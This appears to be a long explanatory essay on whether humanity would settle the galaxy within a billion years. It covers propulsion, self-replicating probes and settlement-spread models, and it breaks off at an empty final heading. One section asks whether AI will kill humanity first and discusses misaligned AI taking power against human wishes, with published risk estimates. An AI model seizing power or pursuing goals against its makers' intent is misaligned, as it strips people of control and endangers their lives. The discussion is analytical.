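# Would humanity transform the galaxy within a billion years, and would AI kill it first?

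## What the two claims say

Two claims recur in what philosophers, physicists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have written about humanity's long-run future. The first is that humanity, given about a billion years and some incentive, would inevitably spread through the Milky Way and reshape it. The second is that AI will kill humanity before that can happen. These are separate claims, and most of the evidence for one has little bearing on the other, though people sometimes present them as a single view.

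### Distances and times

A light-year, the distance light travels in a year, is 9.5 trillion kilometres, according to NASA. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.25 light-years away. The disc of the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across and the galaxy holds a few hundred billion stars, according to the European Space Agency's *Anatomy of the Milky Way* (2018). The Sun is about halfway between the centre and the rim.

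Spacecraft have covered almost none of this. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, reached a distance of one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, as Rediff's *At 1 light day away, Voyager 1 has gone where nothing has* (2026) reported. That took 49 years, and at the same rate a light-year would take about 18,000 years.

A billion years is still very long compared with human history. Humanity has existed for less than 0.01% of the more than three billion years that life has been on Earth, according to OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press. That comes to roughly 300,000 years. If a billion years were squeezed into one calendar year, our species' past would fill about two and a half hours, and the roughly 10,000 years since farming began would fill about five minutes. Astronomers also expect the brightening Sun to make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years.

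### The first claim

Transforming the galaxy means establishing lasting human or human-made activity at most of its usable stars, those with enough nearby material and light to sustain a settlement or factory. A few hundred colonies near the Sun would fall far short, but the definition does not require a Dyson swarm (a very large number of collectors around a star that capture much of its light) at each star. The claim that humanity would capture starlight on a large scale is stronger and needs its own argument.

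The words "human-made" matter because many accounts of how this would happen rely on uncrewed craft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. These are called self-replicating probes, or von Neumann probes. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Jay Olson describes a probe that finds a world, lands, builds infrastructure and eventually makes copies, which leave to do the same elsewhere. The probes could be cheap and unreliable, Olson adds, because their numbers would keep growing even if only a small fraction survived. In *Our Next Billion Years*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a version in which the probe need not carry its instructions, because it builds a large antenna on arrival and receives them from home at the speed of light. People could follow as data, since a person's DNA takes about two gigabytes, and machines at the far end would raise the child.

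"Left to its own devices" means that no alien civilisation interferes and that AI does not kill everyone first. Everything else that could stop humanity remains possible, including wars, engineered plagues, asteroid strikes and loss of interest. "Given about a billion years" is better read as meaning that about a billion years pass, whether or not humanity survives them. The phrase could also mean that humanity does survive that long, but this would make the claim much easier to defend, because survival is a large part of what is in doubt.

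"Inevitable" means a probability close to 1. A 70% chance would be remarkable, but it would not make the outcome inevitable. Writers on this subject easily slide from "possible" to "likely" to "certain". Tegmark holds that after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, settling other galaxies would be possible and the question would be how fast it could go. That is a claim about what could be done. Olson goes further and forecasts a launch late this century and a Milky Way full of life less than a million years later. But he grants that he is "glossing over major problems and breakthroughs", and his forecast assumes that humanity survives until the launch.

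The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful case for something like the claim that time alone can turn a possibility into a near-certainty. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he sorts possible futures into four families: extinction, endlessly repeated collapse and recovery, a permanent plateau, and "posthumanity", by which he means a level of technology or wealth that radically changes the human condition. Repeated collapse becomes much less likely as the timescale grows. Suppose each cycle lasts 10,000 years and has a 1% chance of ending the pattern for good, through either extinction or a breakthrough. A billion years contains 100,000 such cycles, so the chance that the pattern survives them all is 0.99 to the power of 100,000, a decimal with more than 400 zeros before its first nonzero digit. The pattern could avoid this only if the chance of breaking out shrank towards zero quickly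 enough over successive cycles. Bostrom gives the plateau somewhat better prospects, because a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might prevent change, but that too looks less likely the longer it has to last.

He also proposes what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, the idea that if scientific and technological effort never effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Those capabilities presumably include interstellar travel, if starships are physically possible.

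The argument is good, but it doesn't establish the first claim, for two reasons. First, a long stretch of time leaves little room for intermediate outcomes, but it doesn't determine which of the two remaining outcomes will happen, and the cumulative chance of extinction can only rise. Second, as Bostrom says, obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it.

### Karnofsky's three views

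The best-known recent case for taking a galactic future seriously is *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky argues by comparing three positions.

His own position is that advanced AI has a good chance of setting off an explosion in productivity by 2100. A civilisation with that much science and industry could soon afterwards start sending spacecraft across the galaxy. The craft would mine materials, build robots and computers, and found settlements that draw power from stars and support huge numbers of people, or of "digital descendants", minds that run on computers. Karnofsky puts this on a timeline of the whole galaxy, with nearly 14 billion years behind us and tens of billions ahead. For the expansion itself he pencils in 1.4 billion years, which he gets by dividing the distance to the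 galaxy's outer edge by the speed of a fast existing spacecraft. He thinks this is probably a massive overestimate. (Voyager's pace gives nearly the same answer. The far rim is about 75,000 light-years from the Sun, and at 18,000 years per light-year the trip takes some 1.35 billion years. A billion-year deadline therefore calls for faster ships than Voyager, though on distance alone not enormously faster.)

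The second position is the "conservative" one. Someone who holds it agrees that humanity will expand through the galaxy but thinks Karnofsky expects this far too soon. Perhaps AI has deep limits and the technology takes 500 years. Karnofsky then considers a much longer delay, in which growth stagnates, today's civilisations crumble, others rise and fall, and the ability to expand arrives only after 100,000 years. Even that delay would be too short to see if the past 14 billion years were drawn across a screen 2,000 pixels wide, because each pixel would cover seven million years. Either way, people alive now would be at the very start of the brief period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up.

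That leaves the "skeptical" view, that the expansion never happens. Karnofsky lists several possible reasons. Star travel, or building with robots on other worlds, might be effectively impossible. Expansion might be possible but not happen, because nobody wants it or because its opponents block it. Settlements might not last for billions of years. Humanity might destroy itself first. Aliens might get there before us, or might have already spread and be hiding. We might be living in a simulation. He also allows for reasons he has not thought of.

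His title reflects his conclusion that each of these positions requires believing something extraordinary. Anyone who thinks expansion has a decent chance has to accept that we live at an extremely unusual time. Being sure it will never happen requires great confidence that technology won't allow it, that all future people will choose against it, or that humanity will go extinct first. He sees the same tension in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no one seems to have filled the galaxy when doing so looks feasible.

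On the first claim, Karnofsky gives galactic settlement less than an even chance, because he thinks the skeptical possibilities together add up to more than 50%. He would still feel "very weird" calling those possibilities overwhelmingly likely, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could deny that settlement is at least reasonably likely. His essay is the one people are most likely to cite for humanity's galactic destiny, but it does not support the word "inevitable", and he never meant it to. He says it is hard to have a confident view on whether expansion would be good, and he worries in particular that it might prevent other forms of life from ever emerging.

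The comparison is limited by its choice of scale. "Wild" describes how unusual our position would be, which doesn't determine its probability. The difference between the first starship leaving in 2100 and in the year 102,000 is too small to see on a galactic chart, but it matters a great deal if dangerous AI is decades away.

### The second claim

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and research. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. Karnofsky uses "misaligned" more narrowly, for an advanced AI whose objectives are incompatible with human existence. That definition assumes a catastrophe, but an AI with the wrong goals can be too weak to hurt anyone or have no reason to want people dead.

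AI takeover and AI extinction also differ. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes, and people may or may not survive. AI extinction is the death of all humans caused by AI, and it does not require a takeover. For example, people could use an AI to design a weapon that kills everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, counts a takeover as causing extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of it and because of it. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance of extinction, and on average about half of the people alive at the time would die. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. John Clark Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects most outcomes to involve either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because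 he thinks humans would fight back. Treating a probability of takeover as a probability of extinction assumes that every takeover would end in extinction.

The second claim, worded as "AI *will* kill humanity first", also needs a probability close to 1. Few of the people who worry about it professionally go that far. They usually give a probability with a deadline. For example, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (September 2026) reports an estimate of more than 10% within ten years from a safety researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company. A risk of that size would be appalling, but the second claim, as worded, would still be more likely false than true over those ten years.

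"Before that can happen" also needs a reference point. The natural one is launch capability, which means being able to send craft that reach another star and start a settlement or factory that can send more craft. Until then, a disaster in one solar system could reach everyone.

### Why the claims come apart, and how to test the first

The first claim is that humanity would transform the galaxy within a billion years if AI did not kill it. The second is that AI will kill humanity first. The claims are logically independent, so someone could consistently be certain of both, or reject both because they think AI is harmless and interstellar travel is unachievable. Even proof that AI was about to kill everyone would not affect the first claim, because it only describes what would happen otherwise.

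In practice, the two claims share a cause. Karnofsky and Tegmark think the AI that might kill everyone would also bring starships within reach soon. So a person who raises one estimate because AI is advancing quickly should probably reconsider the other.

The first claim is about humanity, but some estimates that seem to support it cover more than humanity. In a comment on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance that some event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%. This supports the first claim less strongly than it seems to, because "Earth-originating life" in his sense includes an AI that has pushed humanity aside and leaves without it, as well as any capable species that might evolve after us. His figure also covers only events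 before 2100, so it excludes the possibility that a civilisation destroys itself in the year 3000 or never wants to go.

The first claim itself can be split into three steps:

P(humanity transforms the galaxy) = P(it survives until launch capability) × P(someone launches and is not stopped, given survival) × P(settlement then spreads and lasts, given launch)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the steps before it, so the multiplication holds even if the steps influence one another. Most of Karnofsky's skeptical possibilities affect one of these factors. Self-destruction and the impossibility of star travel both lower the first, which requires surviving until star travel is possible. Lack of interest and successful obstruction lower the second, and colonies dying out would lower the third.

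The result is inevitable only if all three factors are near 1, so a doubter needs to show only that one of them is low. If each factor is 0.9, which is generous for anything so far off, the product is 0.73. That makes the result likely, but with more than a one-in-four chance of failing. For the product to reach 0.95, each factor would have to be about 0.98.

The same arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction, because splitting a future into steps and lowering the probability a little at each can make almost anything look improbable. These steps also allow retries. The second factor is the chance that anyone launches successfully at any time in a billion years, so a failed first expedition, or a thousand years in which nobody wants to go, barely lowers it. But extinction allows no second attempt. If AI kills everyone before humanity is able to launch, the first factor fails and the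 other two no longer matter. A takeover that leaves people alive lowers the second factor instead, since the survivors may have no say in what gets launched.

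## Crossing the distances between stars

Humanity has a limited time to transform the galaxy, because the Sun brightens as it ages. In about 1.1 billion years, it will be 10% brighter than it is now. Earth's average surface temperature will then be around 47 °C, and the oceans will begin to evaporate away.

Life will be in trouble well before that. As Earth warms, rock weathers faster, which removes carbon dioxide that plants need from the air. Most plant species will run short in roughly 500 to 600 million years. Plants such as maize, which photosynthesise more efficiently, could last about another 300 million years. After that, nothing will replace the oxygen that animals breathe. Some plants could survive for 1.2 billion years by more generous estimates, and the last microbes might die out 1.6 to 2.8 billion years from now. A billion years is a fair round figure for how long people could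 live on Earth if nobody intervened to keep it habitable, but the low estimates are nearer half that.

A civilisation that became good at working in space could postpone this deadline. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes a proposal to steer a large asteroid repeatedly past Jupiter and Earth. Each pass would transfer a little of Jupiter's orbital energy to Earth and widen Earth's orbit. Moving Earth to 1.5 times its current distance from the Sun would take about a million passes, one every 6,000 years. That would take six billion years, which is fast enough to keep pace with the Sun's brightening. People could also live in enclosed habitats elsewhere in the solar system.

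### Travel times and energy

Voyager 1, at about 17 kilometres per second, is a little too slow to cross the galaxy within a billion years. The table gives the time for a direct, nonstop crossing and the kinetic energy of a 10 kg probe.

| Speed | To Proxima Centauri | Across the disc | Energy for 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 km/s (Voyager 1) | 75,000 years | 1.8 billion years | 0.4 megawatt-hours |
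| 100 km/s | 12,700 years | 300 million years | 14 megawatt-hours |
| 1% of light speed | 425 years | 10 million years | 12.5 gigawatt-hours |
| 10% of light speed | 43 years | 1 million years | 1,250 gigawatt-hours |

The energies come from E = mv²/2. One per cent of light speed is about 3 million metres per second, so a 10 kg probe needs ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)², or 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station generates in half a day. Because the speed is squared, going ten times faster takes a hundred times as much energy. It saves only nine million years out of a billion, so the first claim gives no reason to go faster.

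Ten kilograms is probably far too little for a machine that has to build a factory when it arrives. A 500-tonne machine travelling at 1% of light speed would need about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ joules, or eight days of the world's electricity consumption, which Ellery puts at 3.2 terawatts. No launcher is perfectly efficient, so the launch would take more energy than that. A rich civilisation could still supply it, and the difficulty is in getting that energy into the ship.

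### Getting up to speed

A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. If the exhaust leaves at speed u and the ship has to change its speed by v, the ship's starting mass divided by its final mass must be e^(v/u). This ratio becomes enormous when v is much bigger than u. Chemical exhaust leaves at 4 or 5 kilometres per second, so a ship using it would need more fuel than there is matter in the visible universe to reach 1% of light speed.

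In nuclear electric propulsion, a fission reactor makes electricity, and electric fields fling charged atoms out of the back. A future engine of this kind might have an exhaust speed of 100 km/s, which is better than engines now in service. Reaching 1% of light speed would still take about ten trillion tonnes at the start for every tonne left after accelerating. Reaching 100 km/s would take only 2.7 tonnes at the start per tonne delivered, or 7.4 if the ship also has to brake. At that speed, a ship could cross the galaxy in under a third of the available billion years, provided its machinery can survive the 12,700 years it would take to reach even the nearest star.

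Progress on nuclear engines of any kind has been slow. In 2023 NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose contractors for DRACO, a test of the simpler nuclear thermal engine, in which the reactor heats the propellant directly. DARPA has since cancelled DRACO, according to The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power*.

Fusion would do far better, because its reaction products move so fast. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) put the effective exhaust speed of a fusion rocket at about 8% of light speed, and that of a very efficient fission rocket at about 4%. Nobody has built a fusion rocket, and the fuel could be hard to get. Project Daedalus, a 1970s British design study for an uncrewed starship, called for 20,000 tonnes of helium-3, a rare form of helium. Ellery cites an estimate that a thousand robotic craft floating in Jupiter's atmosphere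 would need 20 years to collect that much.

A light sail avoids the rocket equation because the laser that pushes it stays behind, so the craft carries no propellant. Light carries momentum, so a beam of power P that bounces straight back off a mirror pushes on it with a force of 2P/c, where c is the speed of light. A 100-gigawatt laser would exert only about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of one adult, so the method gives very high speeds only to craft that weigh a few grams.

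Ships could also gain speed by swinging close around moving stars, which would add some of each star's motion to their own while using almost no fuel. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated self-replicating probes that started at roughly Voyager's speed in a box of 200,000 stars. The probes needed about 5 to 10 million years to visit every star with ordinary flight, and about one million with slingshots. But the slingshot probes never stop, and the simulation makes the very optimistic assumption that they can build perfect copies of themselves in flight from the thin gas between stars.

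### Stopping at the other end

A probe that flies past a star at thousands of kilometres per second can take pictures but can't build anything, so launch capability, as defined earlier, includes the ability to stop at the destination.

A rocket has to carry its braking fuel through the launch, so the fuel requirements for launching and stopping multiply. Ellery estimates that giving Daedalus a way to stop would multiply its fuel by 38, mostly because it travels so fast. Using Armstrong and Sandberg's exhaust speeds, a probe launched by some other means at 10% of light speed would have to weigh about 12 times its final mass to stop with a fission rocket. At 1% of light speed, it would have to weigh only 29% more than its final mass.

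A ship may also be able to brake with a magnetic sail, a large loop of superconducting wire whose field pushes against the thin charged gas between stars. The drag slows the ship, so it can carry little fuel. A laser sail on its first trip to a star has no laser at the far end to slow it down.

### Where Breakthrough Starshot stands

The most serious recent attempt at an interstellar mission did not include a way to slow down. In 2016 the investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot and pledged $100 million towards a proof of concept. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, a rocket would carry tiny craft into space, each with a sail four metres wide that weighed about a gram. A 100-gigawatt array of lasers on the ground would then push each craft to 20% of light speed in about ten minutes. Some 20 years later it would fly past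 Proxima Centauri and send a signal home.

The project is now on hold, according to its executive director, Pete Worden. Scientific American portrays it as having fizzled out when most of the money never arrived. Philip Lubin, one of the project's founding scientists, said his group received less than $200,000 over eight years. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, replies that the first phase was only meant to look for fatal flaws, and that the project found none and paused in 2024 to restructure and seek wider support. Benford led the sail team for several years, so he is not a neutral source. He guesses that the first phase cost $25 million.

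The two accounts disagree more about the money than the engineering. Both say the researchers found nothing that rules the idea out. Benford also concedes that the results are at "technology readiness level" 2 of 9, which means the concept is worked out but still needs experiments. Researchers have combined tens of lasers in a laboratory, but the project would need vastly more, with millions of corrections a second for distortion by the atmosphere. They have assembled sail material millimetres across, but the sail would need to be metres across. Benford thinks sending data home may be the greatest challenge.

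Starshot also needs lasers that cost one to five cents per watt, but they now cost about $100 per watt, according to a physicist quoted by Scientific American. At 100 gigawatts, the total would be $10 trillion at the current price and a few billion dollars at the price Starshot needs. The same physicist expected a launch in perhaps 30 or 40 years. Even complete success would only deliver a gram-scale camera that can't stop. That would prove human hardware can reach another star, but it wouldn't bring anyone much closer to settling one.

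### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what it would take for a civilisation much more capable than ours to send a self-replicating probe to every galaxy that a probe could ever reach. Their answer is the usual basis for saying that expansion would take few resources.

They call their method exploratory engineering, which means designing with technology that does not exist but that known physics allows. They assume that people will eventually be able to do on purpose whatever nature does, and that people can automate any task they can perform. Since living things copy themselves and think, the first assumption implies that people will eventually be able to build self-replicating machines and AI. The plan has four steps.

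1. **Take Mercury apart.** Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the power goes into throwing rock into space. Half the rock is good for making solar collectors, which take five years to process and place in orbit, and which then send back power for more digging.

2. **Build the swarm.** The collectors are thin mirrors in orbit round the Sun at about Mercury's distance. There is enough metal for some 4 kg per square metre, the equivalent of a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The finished Dyson swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power.

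3. **Build the probes.** Each carries a 30-gram replicator, and most of the rest is a rocket for stopping. A probe that has to brake from 50% of light speed by fission weighs about 35 tonnes. One that brakes from 80% by fusion weighs 15 tonnes, and one that brakes from 99% with antimatter only 5 kg.

4. **Launch them all.** Electromagnetic guns in space, at 50% efficiency, fire at least two probes at each target galaxy.

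The arithmetic supports the first step, which is to dismantle Mercury and build solar collectors around the Sun. A square kilometre of collector at Mercury's distance receives about 9 gigawatts. After losses, 0.3 gigawatts is left for lifting rock, which takes 9 megajoules per kilogram, so the collector can raise 33 kg every second. In five years, that provides enough material for roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors. If each five-year round multiplied the area by the same factor, six rounds would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the process would take 31 years, with most of the planet removed in the last four.

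The launches then need relatively little energy. The fission version reaches 116 million galaxies and uses the swarm's output for half an hour. The fusion version reaches 762 million and uses that output for six hours, the figure in the paper's title.

These estimates depend almost entirely on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that figure by analogy with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn lands in soil and air that suit it, while the replicator would probably land on an asteroid. Their upper limit for its mass is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas. At that mass, the launches would take between 754 and 11,400 years. They also acknowledge that their assumptions may be least conservative for the fission engine, which extracts 90% of the theoretical energy.

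The Milky Way alone is a far easier target, because the probes can travel slowly. On the same assumptions about the swarm, but with the heavy 500-tonne replicator, a launch speed of 1% of light speed and a fission rocket for braking, sending one probe to each of 250 billion stars would use about three hours of the swarm's output. The swarm isn't necessary, though, because launching a single such probe would use about three weeks of today's world electricity supply, and its descendants could spread to the other stars.

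The gun is a harder problem, because reaching 1% of light speed at 1,000 times Earth's gravity takes a run of about 460,000 kilometres, longer than the distance to the Moon. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using lasers or particle beams to avoid needing such a long barrel. They also acknowledge that showing something is compatible with physics is much easier than estimating when, how or whether anyone could build it.

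### Dust and radiation

At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive one such impact but nothing bigger, and that it travels folded to a cross-section of one square centimetre. Using the density of dust between galaxies, they estimate that 40 probes must be launched towards each galaxy at that speed for one to arrive. Space inside the Milky Way is much dustier, and they concede that launching at these speeds directly from the Sun may not work.

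Slower ships face much less danger from impacts. At 1% of light speed, a grain would have to be about 120,000 times heavier to hit with the same energy. That is roughly a grain of sand half a millimetre across, and those are rare. A real probe would still need a shield, because its front would be larger than a square centimetre and centuries of smaller impacts would wear it away. But its survival would depend much less on luck than that of the fastest probes.

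Hydrogen between the stars also becomes more dangerous with speed, because it hits a moving ship as a beam of particles. At 1% of light speed, each proton arrives with about 47,000 electronvolts, and a thin outer layer stops it. At half the speed of light, it arrives with 145 million electronvolts, about the energy hospitals use to reach tumours deep in the body. Cosmic rays, the high-energy particles that fill the galaxy, strike at any speed, so a slow ship absorbs more of them over its longer journey. Machines can cope by keeping several copies of their instructions, comparing them and repairing the differences. People would need metres of shielding around their living quarters.

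### Machines that last, and machines that copy themselves

Voyager 1 has been flying for 49 years. Ellery estimates that a probe travelling at 10% of light speed would have to stay reliable for 200 years to reach the nearest likely habitable planet of a Sun-like star, assuming it can repair itself from stores on board. At 1% of light speed, the trip would take 2,000 years. No one has built a complex machine that works for that long. Sending more probes offers limited protection, because they may all fail in the same way. Nicholson and Forgan cite modelling by the physicist Daniel Cartin in which component failures could thwart a fleet of fixed size even in the Sun's neighbourhood, and a larger fleet did not fully solve the problem.

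Self-replication is the proposed solution, because a probe that arrives in poor condition can build new ones. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, argues for picturing the replicator as a collection of machines rather than a single one that divides like a bacterium. Robots would prospect and mine, a slow assembler would turn ore into components, and a large factory built from those components would make new robots and assemblers. Following Freitas, he estimates the mass of a probe with its fuel at around 10 million tonnes. He also judged that the necessary AI was far beyond what was possible in 2012. AI has improved greatly since then, but the hardware has improved much less.

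In theory, the hardware looks close. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes an earlier plan for a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-tonne seed, and cites work by Philip Metzger's team suggesting that a self-replicating industry in space could take just a few decades to establish. Ellery's more ambitious scenario starts with a 10-tonne factory on the Moon that makes two copies of itself every six months, tripling the number of factories each time. After 13 rounds, or six and a half years, there would be about 1.5 million factories. Together they would produce 90 million tonnes of goods a year, more than the United States' output of raw steel, and could build the body of a Daedalus starship in under a month.

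These projections are for a factory that doesn't exist, and the laboratory results are much more modest. In *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025), Ellery's group reported printing the parts of a simple electric motor, which matters because nearly every machine in such a factory would need motors. The researchers assembled the motor by hand, and it performed poorly because they could not print the wire coils densely enough. They regard it as a significant step, and it is one, but progress has been slow. In an earlier interview for Live Science's *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, Ellery had expected a fully functioning printed motor within a few months. RepRap, a well-known printer designed to copy itself, makes only some of its own plastic parts.

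Electronics are harder still. Ellery says in *Researchers Developing Self-Replicating 3D Printers for the Moon* that making modern solid-state chips on the Moon would be "virtually impossible", so he proposes vacuum tubes, which need little more than glass and a few metals. Bringing chips from Earth only postpones the problem. At one kilogram per factory, 1.5 million factories would need 1,500 tonnes of chips, or 150 times the mass of the seed. The problem is worse for an interstellar probe, because any part it can't make from local material will eventually run out, and its descendants will then stop reproducing.

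Copying errors could also build up. Barlow expects it to take about 1,000 generations of probes to explore the whole galaxy. He notes that this would involve some 400 billion replicators in total, far fewer than the number of cell divisions in one human lifetime. Nicholson and Forgan think this is the wrong comparison, since each probe would contain a great many parts that can go wrong. They still doubt that the danger would stop every civilisation from trying. Ellery would use error-correcting codes and a built-in limit on the number of generations, which would have to be above 1,000 for the probes to explore the whole galaxy.

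### Sending people

A crewed ship has all of these problems and several of its own. At 1% of light speed, the trip to Proxima Centauri takes 425 years, or about 17 human generations. Because people can't yet be made dormant for the journey as a machine can, the ship would have to recycle its air, water and food throughout, without resupply. Its society would also have to stay stable, even though the later generations never chose to go.

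Carrying passengers also rules out the most efficient launchers. The Starshot sail would accelerate at 40,000 times Earth's gravity. To keep the acceleration comfortable for people, the electromagnetic gun would have to be three times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun. A crew would therefore need a rocket or a very long, gentle push. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship full of couples with a factory would technically count as a self-replicating probe, but they set it aside because it would weigh thousands of tonnes and have many social problems.

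Ellery thinks it makes sense to send machines first. They would survey the destination, and the same self-replicating industry would build both the "worldships" that carry people and the habitats they would live in when they arrive. If Tegmark's idea of sending people as data worked, nobody would have to spend centuries in a worldship. Either way, human settlement of distant stars depends on a machine that can build a copy of itself from raw rock, and the people working hardest on one have not yet managed to print a good motor.

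## How settlement would spread across the galaxy

If someone builds a machine that can copy itself from raw rock and sends one to another star, settlements could in theory fill the galaxy quickly. If every settlement founds one more in a given period, the total doubles, and reaching 100 billion systems takes about 36 doublings. At one doubling every 10,000 years, that would take 360,000 years.

Probes that can't copy themselves would explore the galaxy very slowly. In *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, Bjørk simulated eight large probes, each carrying eight smaller ones, that flew past stars at 10% of light speed and never built anything. They took 292 million years to explore about 4% of the galaxy. At that pace, the rest would take another seven billion years.

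Doubling alone gives far too short a time, because a craft at 1% of light speed needs 10 million years to cross the disc. Settlements in the middle also soon run out of empty stars nearby, so only those close to the settlement front, the moving boundary between settled and unsettled stars, can send craft to new ones. The number of settlements then grows with the volume behind the front. That volume increases with the cube of the elapsed time at first, and with the square once the front has reached the top and bottom of the disc, which is only about 1,000 light-years thick. The time needed therefore depends mainly on how fast the front moves.

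### Early estimates

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that ships carrying people at a tenth of light speed would cross the galaxy in about 650,000 years. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler made a similar argument for self-replicating probes. Bjørk gives Tipler's range as 4 million to 300 million years, depending on the probes' speed. Eric Jones simulated settlement driven by population growth and found that the edge of the settled region moved at 6% of the ships' speed, as Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues recount in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2020). At that rate, settlers using Hart's ships would cross the disc in about 17 million years.

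The main dissent came from William Newman and the astronomer Carl Sagan, whose 1978 report *Galactic Civilizations* became a journal article in 1981. They argued that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed at which settlement spreads, which is slower because a colony has to build itself up before it can launch ships. They compared this with how the Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Spain, the Spanish reached America, and Americans explored the solar system. Each step took centuries or longer, and the earlier societies had usually declined by the time the later ones set out.

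Newman and Sagan's model treats settlement as diffusion, the process that spreads ink through still water, and adds local population growth up to a ceiling. The speed of the front is proportional to the square root of the product of the population's growth rate and the share of people who emigrate each year. They chose growth of 0.01% a year and emigration of one person in 100 million a year, roughly equivalent to Earth launching a ship of 10,000 people every century. The front then advances by about a millionth of a parsec a year, or 1 kilometre per second, which is a seventeenth of Voyager 1's speed. The front would take some 30 billion years to cross the disc.

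Slow population growth causes most of the delay. A colony of 10,000 people that grows by 0.01% a year takes about 138,000 years to reach 10 billion. At 2% a year, close to the world's growth rate when Newman and Sagan wrote, it would take about 700 years. They remark that even faster-than-light travel would not change their answer much.

They expected slow growth because a civilisation growing at 2% a year would fill every habitable planet within 160 light-years in about 500 years, even if it spread outwards at the speed of light. After that, its growth would have to slow. They concluded that any society able to travel between the stars must already have learned to live with almost no growth.

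Drake summarises their result as a settlement time of about 10 billion years, roughly the age of the galaxy. Their own best-known figure, 13 billion years, is instead how long the nearest civilisation to ours would have to last for its settlement front to reach Earth if it had strictly zero growth, as Cotta and Morales (2009) explain in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*.

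The weak point in the argument is the link between overcrowding and launching ships. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, reply that overcrowding is a poor reason to build a starship, because one could never carry enough people to relieve it. The Europeans who crossed the oceans to found colonies were few, and they left for many social and political reasons. A world with a stable population could send out a ship every 10,000 years for any reason, and stability might help, since a society that lasts longer has more chances to launch. The link is weaker still for self-replicating probes, because a factory doesn't need to fill a planet with people before it builds the next probe. Newman and Sagan were right that the waiting time between launches matters, but they assumed a very long wait of 138,000 years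 and treated the stars as fixed.

### A front among moving stars

Stars near the Sun drift relative to one another at about 30 kilometres per second, which is 10 light-years every 100,000 years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues built this drift into a model of the front. They left motives out and described the settlers with four quantities:

- the range d, the farthest a craft can travel in one hop
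- the speed of the craft
- the relaunch time, which a settlement needs to build and send its next craft
- the usable fraction f, the share of star systems where a settlement can survive

Ships with a short range would have to take long detours between stars. Reactor's *The Fermi Paradox, Percolation, and Inbreeding* (2026) gives the example of Tau Ceti, which is 12 light-years away. A ship limited to hops of 7.7 light-years would have to follow a chain of stars 60 light-years long to get there.

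Range and usable fraction combine into a single number. With the density of stars near the Sun, it is

η = 2.3 × f × (d / 10 light-years)³

This is the average number of usable systems in a cube whose sides are as long as the range. The sphere a craft can reach has about four times the volume of that cube, so it contains about four times as many usable systems. Because the range is cubed, doubling it makes η eight times bigger.

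If the stars stood still, η would determine whether settlement could spread at all. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues scattered points at random through a box and counted how many a traveller could reach by hopping between them. When η was above about 0.88, nearly all the points belonged to one connected network. At that value, the fourth-nearest usable system is, on average, just within range. At lower values, the network increasingly breaks into separate clusters, and a settlement front can stall at the edge of one. With a range of 10 light-years, 38% of systems must be usable for η to reach 0.88.

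Drift removes these permanent dead ends, because a settlement with no target in range can wait for one to move into range. With a range of 10 light-years, the average wait is about 13,800 years divided by f. But if η is below about 0.32, the waits are so long that a front advancing by craft alone would move more slowly than the average star. Faster craft would not help, because nearly all the time is spent waiting.

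At such low densities, settlement spreads through the motion of the stars. A settled star drifts through unsettled space, and its people or machines send a craft to each usable system that comes within reach. Those systems drift off in other directions, and the settlers there do the same. The fastest stars lead the advance, and in a large sample the fastest moves at two to three and a half times the average speed. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues take 100 kilometres per second as a reasonable figure. At that speed, crossing 100,000 light-years takes 300 million years. In their model, crossing the galaxy can take no longer than this, whatever the speed and range of the craft or the fraction of usable systems, because the front moves at the speed of the craft-driven advance or of the fastest stars, whichever is greater.

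### Two cases

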